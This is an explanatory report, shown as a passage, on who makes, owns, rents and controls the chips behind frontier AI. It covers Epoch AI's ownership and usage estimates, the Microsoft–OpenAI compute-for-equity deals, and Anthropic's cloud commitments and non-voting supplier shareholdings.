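# Who owns and controls the computing power behind frontier AI

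## Who makes, owns and uses frontier AI compute

Frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones at any given time, run on specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The industry calls this computing capacity "compute". Developers use it for experiments, for training models (weeks of calculations that adjust a model's internal numbers to fit huge amounts of data) and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Most of the chips are GPUs, which were developed from graphics processors, and most GPUs come from the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. A large data center holds tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, networked so that many can work on one job.

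The companies that develop frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, often do not own these chips. Nobody publishes a full register of who owns or uses them. Much of what outsiders know comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines information from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

### Why compute limits who can train a frontier model

The largest training runs have grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen only about 49% a year since 2023. Developers made up the difference by running more chips for longer, and the cost of training rose about 3.5-fold a year. With compute growing fivefold a year, a developer that reached the frontier with a three-month run would need fifteen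 months on the same chips to match the next year's runs. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts that run among the largest known at the time. The largest known data center now, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s.

The final training run uses only part of a lab's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Other labs show the same pattern. Without enough chips for experiments, a lab would have no good way to decide what to train in its final run.

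Money doesn't fully solve this, because there are not enough chips to buy. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Still, companies with limited compute can build models that come fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) judged openly downloadable models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, to be not too far behind frontier models in quality, although Chinese companies together own only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute.

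### From chip design to lab

The supply chain starts with a handful of chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Nvidia is far ahead, with about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to the same manufacturer, TSMC, which makes most of its chips in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch the circuits onto silicon and are made only by ASML in the Netherlands. The most expensive component of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. TSMC then joins the memory and the processor in one package. A delay at any of these steps can hold up the others, and Epoch AI thinks memory was perhaps the most constrained in late 2025. A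 newcomer with a good design would struggle to get it built, because the four American designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025, by value, according to Epoch AI.

Finished chips usually go to a server maker and then to whoever is equipping a data center. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the five largest American data center companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The owner of the chips may not own the building. Oracle, for example, leases its data centers and spends the vast majority of its capital budget on the computing equipment inside them.

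All of the hyperscalers except Meta are also major cloud companies, which rent out computers they own. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. Capacity is sometimes rented twice, as when Microsoft rents it from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. The lab that uses the chips may never have dealt directly with the company that designed them.

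### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips tells you little when one chip does several times the work of another. Epoch therefore converts everything into H100-equivalents, or H100e, taking as its yardstick the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The formula is short:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak speed ÷ the H100's peak speed)

Peak speed here means the most 8-bit operations (calculations on low-precision numbers, now common in AI) a chip can do per second. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 can do 1,299 trillion, about two-thirds as many as an H100, so the roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Indiana campus count as about 470,000 H100e.

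The weakness of H100e is that it compares chips by the peak speeds on their specification sheets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the unit an imperfect proxy. A chip also has to fetch data from memory and exchange it with neighbouring chips, and a fast processor spends much of its time idle if the data arrive slowly. The conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, according to Epoch AI. It can be badly off for inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li of Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit speed grew only 2.6 times. Two companies with the same number of H100e may therefore be able to serve very different numbers of users.

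### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its earlier estimate was about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both versions show the share rising, but revisions to Epoch's inputs can change the figures by a few percentage points.

Google is the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it owns around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. TPUs supply almost 4 million of these (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other four hyperscalers got most of their compute from Nvidia, so Google depends far less than they do on another company's chips. Meta owned about a tenth of the world total. Outside the hyperscalers, the neoclouds are probably the most important group. Other groups include businesses that buy their own chips, national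 laboratories, and government-backed projects, although companies seem to own most of the hardware in those projects too.

Neither Nvidia nor its customers publish a list of who bought what, so Epoch AI starts its estimates from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. To divide that half among individual companies, Epoch uses estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. It then checks the result against each company's reported capital spending on buildings and equipment. The analysts put Meta's share at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue. That would have meant Nvidia chips took up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, just as Meta was investing heavily in AI. This looked wrong, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. TPUs and Trainium chips are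 easier to attribute, because Epoch can assign them to Google and Amazon respectively.

These estimates are careful but involve a good deal of judgement, and Epoch uses "own" loosely. Some data centers in the count belong partly to outside investors, and some chips are collateral for loans. When a lab rents from a cloud company, Epoch counts the compute as the cloud company's.

The ownership series ends in December 2025 because Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 as not yet final. Sales since then have been large. Josh You of Epoch reported in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 2 million H100e. That is more than half of the TPU compute Google had owned nine months earlier. Adding the whole amount to Google's total would be a mistake, though, because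 Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic, in 2026.

### Who uses them

Ownership and use of compute differ most at the labs. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the total compute five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main owners of the hardware |
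|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

The evidence behind these rows varies a lot in quality. It is best for OpenAI, which disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimated which Nvidia chips that power would run, given what Nvidia was selling at the time. It also made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the going rental prices. That estimate was 1.64 million H100e, close to the first.

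The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch widened the range because a rival's pitch to investors is not ideal evidence. The known size of Amazon's Indiana campus, which mainly or only serves Anthropic, is at least consistent with a total above a million.

Google DeepMind presents a different difficulty, because Epoch AI has a decent idea of how much compute Google owns but a much weaker one of how Google divides it between its AI lab, its cloud customers and products such as search and advertising. Google owned 4.98 million H100e, about 69% of that was running, and DeepMind's work used perhaps 46% of the running part, which comes to about 1.58 million. The 46% could be anything from 32% to 67%. Meta's figure has the same problem, since ranking posts and advertisements also uses AI chips, and Epoch AI calls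 its estimate of Meta's split "pretty rough". OpenAI comes out slightly ahead of DeepMind, but the ranges overlap too much to tell which had more.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, probably because of money and time. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, enough H100s to match Anthropic's compute would have cost about $40 billion. Newer chips give more computation per dollar, and Amazon's are cheaper, so the chips would actually have cost less, but servers, buildings and power would have added to the total. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, while Microsoft's capital investments that year were about $110 billion. Anthropic could not have afforded to buy that much compute outright, but it could rent it for an annual bill, reportedly $6.8 billion, that investors were willing to help cover. Renting also avoided the wait for construction. A gigawatt-scale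 data center takes about two years to build, and OpenAI was tripling its capacity every year, while cloud companies already had sites, power and orders for chips.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the exception. Before SpaceX bought it, it was the only major independent developer that owned most of its compute.

### A worked example: the labs that rent

How much of the world's AI compute do the two big renters use between them? Adding the medians for OpenAI and Anthropic gives

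1.743 million + 1.190 million = 2.933 million H100e.

The world total is harder to pin down than it sounds. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but a chip takes weeks or months to go from the seller's accounts into a working data center. If the delay is one quarter, Epoch AI reckons that about 16 million were running; if it is two quarters, about 12 million. Since the labs' figures describe chips in use, the total for running chips is the right one to divide by:

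2.933 million ÷ 16 million ≈ 18%.

Dividing by everything sold would give 15%, and assuming the two-quarter delay would give 24%. If the denominator stays at 16 million, the low ends of both labs' ranges give 13% and the high ends give 24%. Epoch's own estimate is 15–20%.

Epoch also counts compute differently for Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the labs' models through their own cloud services. Epoch includes the compute behind those services for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which did not pay for it. Including it for OpenAI might raise that lab's figure by up to a quarter and the combined share to about 21%.

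So two companies that own almost no chips were using about a fifth of the world's working AI compute, which makes them very large customers. How easily they could replace a supplier, or what would happen to their capacity in a dispute with one, depends on their contracts. All five developers in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million, so these figures don't show that frontier labs dominate AI compute. Much of the rest probably goes to recommendation systems, smaller developers, and models for images, video or biology.

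The figure for the two labs' share is also a year old, and the share has probably grown since. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. If the two labs together kept up OpenAI's pace and the world's stock kept tripling each year, their share would double in about two and a half years. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than its cloud bill for all of 2025.

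### Four kinds of control

There are at least four kinds of control over this compute, and different parties often hold them. For example, SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Anthropic rents it, Nvidia supplied the chips, and the site is subject to American law.

Owning the hardware is the most obvious kind of control. The owner can physically switch the machines off and choose the next tenant when a lease runs out, but it may still have to answer to joint-venture partners or to lenders with a claim on the chips.

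A lab can contract to use chips it does not own. It then decides what runs on them, which is most of what matters day to day, but only within the contract's terms and until the contract ends. Some arrangements give the lab even less control. For example, when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own cloud customers, OpenAI probably cannot switch those chips to research.

Chip designers, above all Nvidia, decide who receives new chips, and their choices matter most when demand exceeds supply. TSMC and the memory makers have a similar power because they divide their output among the designers. This power does not extend to chips that are already installed, but most installed compute is recent. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a company that received no new chips that year would have seen its share of the total fall by two-thirds.

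Legal authority belongs to governments, and it can override the other three. A government can forbid a sale, restrict a rental or give orders to an owner. The United States is in an unusually strong position because 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up on its territory, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and because the biggest designers and owners are American companies. It has used this authority mostly on exports, restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had still brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Even the low estimate is more than ten times as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

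## Microsoft and OpenAI: cloud capacity in exchange for equity

Until January 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to rent chips from any other supplier. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor. The two companies had made a compute-for-equity deal, in which a supplier invests in a lab and the lab commits to buy the supplier's computing capacity.

### How a compute-for-equity deal works

Microsoft promised to invest a total of $13 billion in OpenAI and had paid $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2025, according to *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026* (2026), Game Industry Library's summary of Microsoft's quarterly accounts. Some of the investment was credit to spend on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, instead of cash. Semafor reported in November 2023 that credit made up a significant portion of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised that January.

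In return, OpenAI had to run its work on Azure. It also gave Microsoft a share of its revenue and a licence to its models, which Microsoft builds into products such as its Copilot assistant. Neither company has confirmed the size of the revenue share, but Ammon News gives the reported figure as 20%.

Suppose Microsoft pays OpenAI one dollar for new shares. OpenAI spends the dollar on renting chips from Azure, and Microsoft records a dollar of cloud revenue. Microsoft has its dollar back, but it now has to supply the computing, which uses electricity and wears out chips. If that costs 60 cents (an invented figure, since Microsoft doesn't publish its margin on OpenAI's business), Microsoft has in effect bought a dollar's worth of shares for 60 cents. Cloud credit has much the same result, except that Microsoft gives OpenAI the right to a dollar's worth of computing instead of cash.

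The money can then circulate again if OpenAI uses the rented chips to answer paying ChatGPT users. For each dollar those users pay, Microsoft receives 20 cents under a 20% revenue share, and OpenAI can spend some of the other 80 cents on more Azure capacity. If OpenAI uses the chips to train a new model instead, there may be no income for months, and it has to find another investor in the meantime.

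The deal appealed to OpenAI because it could pay for compute with shares before it had much revenue. Microsoft got a customer for its new data centers, but if OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose both the value of its stake in OpenAI and one of its biggest data center customers.

Most of what OpenAI pays Microsoft must now come from OpenAI's customers and other backers, though in the early years it may have been just Microsoft's own money coming back. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 shows $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. Everything Microsoft had paid into OpenAI by the end of 2025 would have covered less than half of that. In the next quarter, OpenAI brought in another $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger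 than Bing or Xbox*. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about as much as it had brought in during an average quarter that year.

Microsoft also has to report its share of OpenAI's losses, because it is a large minority shareholder. In its annual report, Microsoft recorded net losses on OpenAI of $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025. It recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026, but this came mainly from the accounting treatment of OpenAI's restructuring and doesn't mean OpenAI had become profitable.

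### From exclusive supplier to primary supplier

Microsoft's rights over OpenAI have shrunk in stages. The table lists the most important stages. An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined point at which AI matches or exceeds human reasoning across a wide range of tasks.

| Terms from | Where OpenAI could get new capacity | Where it could sell its models | Microsoft's licence |
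|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | Azure, unless Microsoft agreed otherwise | API on Azure only | Excluded AGI |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to supply it | API on Azure only | To 2030, excluding AGI |
| October 2025 | Anywhere | API on Azure only until AGI, with exceptions | Exclusive until AGI; runs to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Anywhere | Anywhere, but normally on Azure first | Non-exclusive; runs to 2032 |

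The partnership began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Accounts differ on when Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud supplier. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates this to 2023, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) dates it to 2019. The earlier date looks right, since Microsoft's July 2019 announcement already described an exclusive computing partnership. In 2023, Microsoft invested far more and confirmed that Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API. Microsoft could therefore block a contract with any other cloud company. OpenAI started using Oracle's data centers in 2024, but as an extension of Azure, in an arrangement that included Microsoft.

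OpenAI also had leverage over Microsoft, because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. In principle, the board could cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most valuable technology by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

On 21 January, Microsoft (2025) formally loosened the arrangement for the first time. It announced that it would give up exclusivity on new capacity but keep a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first and could go elsewhere if Microsoft turned it down. Microsoft could still claim any contract it wanted, but it could no longer refuse to supply more chips and also stop others from supplying them. The value of the right of first refusal depended on unpublished details, such as whether Microsoft had to match a competitor's price. Microsoft also wrote that it had "approved" OpenAI's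 plans to build additional capacity, primarily for research and training. Companies don't usually approve their customers' building plans, so the word gives some idea of how much say Microsoft still had.

The bigger change came that October, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft (2025) supported the change and published new terms on the same day. It gave up the right of first refusal, so it could no longer claim or delay OpenAI's contracts with other suppliers. In exchange it got a good deal:

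- a stake of roughly 27%, which it valued at about $135 billion, more than ten times what it had promised to invest
- a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services
- a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI
- a rule that an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI, which weakened OpenAI's lever considerably

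Microsoft also kept the API on Azure until AGI, except for American national security customers, whom OpenAI could now serve on any cloud. OpenAI could also develop some products jointly with other companies, and it was "now able" to release open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) if they met certain capability criteria. These new freedoms suggest that the old contract had restricted both activities, giving a cloud supplier some say over how a lab could release its models. The limit on open-weight models can't have been absolute, because OpenAI had released two of them that August.

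On 27 April the following year, Microsoft (2026) gave up most of its remaining exclusive rights. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products are still due to launch first on Azure, provided Azure supports what they need. OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total cap. These payments no longer depend on whether anyone has built AGI. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

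### Why Microsoft let go

OpenAI wanted more capacity than Microsoft was willing to pay for. By October 2025 it had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending and talked of eventually adding $1 trillion of capacity a year. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) described this as far more than Microsoft would want on its balance sheet. The existing commitments equalled almost thirteen years of Microsoft's capital investment at the 2025 rate. If Microsoft had insisted on exclusivity, it would have had to build all of this capacity itself or hold back a company in which it owned a large stake.

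Other companies were willing to build capacity for OpenAI. Oracle won the largest contract, worth $300 billion according to Rallies' *Microsoft Secures $250B Azure Commitments While Oracle Lands $300B AI Cloud Deal*. News of it came in September 2025, while Microsoft still had its right of first refusal, so Microsoft had presumably passed on the business. On 3 November, six days after Microsoft gave up that right, OpenAI committed to spend at least $38 billion with Amazon's cloud division over seven years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025). The contract took effect immediately and gave OpenAI access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI also had a deal with Google Cloud before the April 2026 revision. OpenAI had made separate arrangements with Nvidia and AMD too.

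With the extension that Amazon and OpenAI signed in February 2026, the big three cloud commitments are:

$250 billion (Microsoft) + $300 billion (Oracle) + $138 billion (Amazon) = $688 billion.

Microsoft's share is about 36%. This estimate is rough, because the contracts run for different periods and the $250 billion comes on top of older Azure commitments. But it is a large drop for a company that was OpenAI's only supplier two years earlier.

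Microsoft was diversifying too. The October terms allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and it invested $5 billion in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic in 2025.

### Amazon's $50 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI is the better documented example of a compute-for-equity deal, because Amazon had to file part of the contract with the US securities regulator. On 27 February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon and agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, slightly more than all the data center power it was using at the end of 2025.

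Amazon's $50 billion investment would cover a little over a third of the $138 billion OpenAI has promised to spend. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports that the investment was part of a $110 billion round, which valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. On those figures, Amazon would own about 6%, a much smaller stake than Microsoft's.

A letter attached to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the terms of the $35 billion. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time before OpenAI listed on a stock exchange. It would have to buy them if OpenAI prepared for a listing or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred, a term whose definition the companies blacked out. Amazon would then have to pay within five business days of OpenAI's notice of a Mandatory Funding Event, or about four weeks after notice of a listing. The obligation was subject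 to regulatory approvals, and Amazon did not have to pay if OpenAI was bankrupt or had agreed to sell itself. The companies also blacked out further conditions concerning their commercial agreements. The commitment would have expired if Amazon had not paid in full by the end of 2028.

Under one clause, if OpenAI's collaboration agreement with Amazon's cloud division ended, so would Amazon's commitment to invest any part of the $35 billion it had not yet paid. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to keep the agreement in force, at least until the money arrived.

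Amazon paid the remaining $35 billion quickly, reporting on 31 July that it had completed the investment, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment, sending the final $35B* (Drecksler, 2026) breaks this down into $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not name any milestone that triggered the payment. There may not have been one, because Amazon was free to buy early. The two instalments fit a voluntary purchase better, since the mandatory event required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares, although the letter did allow partial purchases for legal reasons. Either way, Amazon can no longer threaten to withhold the $35 billion.

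Microsoft's remaining rights still affected this deal. In February 2026 the API was exclusive to Azure, but Microsoft and OpenAI interpreted this as covering only "stateless" requests, in which a program sends a prompt, gets an answer and the connection ends. Amazon and OpenAI announced a "stateful" service, which remembers earlier work. Microsoft said publicly that the original partnership had always allowed such collaborations. But the boundary between stateless and stateful services was awkward, and index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal* presents the April revision as the end of a legal risk. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the revision. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, had complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited its reach among business customers, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership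 to end exclusivity*.

### Did Microsoft govern OpenAI through compute?

This history can be read as showing either that Microsoft governed OpenAI by controlling its compute, or that OpenAI put up with Microsoft until another company would sell it compute, and then left. The best test of Microsoft's power is November 2023, when OpenAI depended completely on Azure.

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion and supplied essentially all of its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. It learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

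Microsoft looked much more powerful by Monday, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, and within five days Altman was back and most of the old board was gone. The threat was credible because Microsoft could offer the staff almost everything they would need to carry on: data centers, money and a licence to OpenAI's existing models. Few other employers had as many chips to spare, and none had the licence.

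It's hard to say how much of the outcome was due to compute. The employees were loyal to Altman, and many had a financial reason to want him back because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares, so they might have revolted even if compute had played no part. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's capacity, and Nadella said that he remained committed to the partnership. After the crisis, Microsoft accepted a non-voting observer seat on the new board, which it gave up in July 2024. If Microsoft had controlled OpenAI through its data centers, it could probably have got more than that.

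OpenAI did move away from Microsoft, but leaving was difficult. OpenAI and Amazon signed a nondisclosure agreement in May 2023, nearly three years before their big deal, and GeekWire suggests that Microsoft's rights were one reason for the delay. OpenAI signed its first Amazon contract six days after Microsoft's right of first refusal ended, which also suggests that a willing seller was not enough while Microsoft could object. In exchange for its release, OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Azure and extended Microsoft's licence. Microsoft used its control over supply mainly as a bargaining tool, and gave it up when keeping it would have meant financing OpenAI's growth alone.

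Competition authorities examined the partnership as well, but it was the companies' own negotiations that produced these revisions.

OpenAI still depends heavily on Microsoft. Ammon News reported that Microsoft's backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts had risen from $392 billion to $625 billion, with 45% of it, or about $281 billion, from OpenAI. Microsoft owns or leases the machines behind those contracts and could physically stop the service. The companies have not published the clauses that would say when it may do so, and there is no public record that Microsoft has tried. Trying now would be expensive, because OpenAI provides about a ninth of Microsoft's revenue, and Oracle and Amazon are ready to take on more of OpenAI's work.

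## Amazon, Google and Anthropic: suppliers that are also shareholders and rivals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three own shares in Anthropic, resell Claude to their cloud customers for a fee, and sell competing AI models. Anthropic had to describe these relationships when it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. It filed its prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November, adding figures left blank in the first version.

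### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's clearest commitments are to the three cloud companies. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by mid-2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The full $276.2 billion is take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. If it had used only $100 billion of Google's capacity by July 2033, it would still owe Google the other $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments.

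*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. It's less clear when the suppliers could suspend service. Anthropic attached 33 documents to its October filing, including its financing agreements with Amazon and Google, but the list in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) doesn't include the cloud contracts. Outsiders therefore can't check on what grounds Amazon or Google could suspend service.

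Press accounts give much larger totals than $276.2 billion, but these totals mostly count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives both $475 billion and $750 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) give about $800 billion. The latest total is $900.9 billion, from *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

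| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $389.9 billion | Kahn | The same three minimums as first filed, plus the most Anthropic might spend with SpaceX |
| $475 billion | Kahn | The $389.9 billion plus other cloud deals, such as those with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda |
| $750 billion | Kahn | The $475 billion plus leases of chips |
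| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz; Downing | A rounded total for Anthropic's contracts for TPUs and GPUs |
| $895.4 billion | Sean | Anthropic's own total for compute and infrastructure on 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations on 10 November, most of them for computing |

In October, Anthropic left the totals in its table of commitments blank, so journalists had to add up the individual deals. The $389.9 billion is the sum of $114.5 billion for Google (the minimum at the time), $110.0 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX. It includes money Anthropic may never pay, because either side can end the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But Anthropic's table leaves out a further $125 billion to $150 billion that the company expects to spend on TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

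How much of the largest totals is firm? Anthropic describes $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion as conditional or open to termination, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*. Some suppliers still need financing, buildings or permits. Subtracting that part gives

$895.4 billion − $213.8 billion = $681.6 billion.

This is probably too high for a take-or-pay figure. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional part falls due in the year to September 2027, but the SpaceX capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it. Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to count most of the SpaceX deal as conditional, even though it could leave the deal during that year. The $276.2 billion for the three clouds, about 31% of the total, is a safer minimum.

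These commitments have grown very quickly. Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable hosting and compute commitments at the end of 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), which relays Reuters' account of a draft prospectus. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that he had to arrange capacity years before knowing how much revenue it would bring in. Anthropic's customers have made few such commitments to it, and Kahn notes that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

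Anthropic has more than enough money for the payments due soon. On 30 September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it owes $70.7 billion over the year from that date. Its November share sales also brought in about $117.6 billion before fees. The risk comes later, because Anthropic expects about half of the $900.9 billion to fall due after 2030, and nobody knows what its revenue will be then.

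### Shares without votes

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion.

Microsoft followed in November 2025, agreeing to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. This was a compute-for-equity deal like Microsoft's earlier one with OpenAI, but much smaller and without exclusivity.

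Seven suppliers bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares in a separate sale at the listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a TSMC company (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's shareholders now span most of the supply chain for AI chips, including a memory maker, the main chip manufacturer, several chip designers and three cloud companies.

None of the shares in that sale carry votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one. Amazon's and Google's stakes consist entirely of Class N shares, which usually become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the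 company, can generally elect a majority of the board.

Amazon's stake is also subject to a 12% cap, yet it owns 14.6% of Anthropic. The cap limits how many of its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) Amazon may convert. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon owns 1.94 billion shares and that converting all the notes would raise its holding to about 3.48 billion, or 23.6% of the company. One possible explanation for the 14.6% is that the contract uses a broader count of shares. Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion includes shares that don't exist yet, such as those employees could obtain through options. At $83 a share, that valuation implies about 18 billion shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion would be about 11% of that total, which is below the cap.

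Amazon can waive the cap, and Google can waive its own cap of 14.99%, so neither reliably protects Anthropic. Shares above the caps would carry no votes, so the caps matter less for control than for how much of Anthropic's profit the two companies could eventually claim.

### Funding with conditions attached

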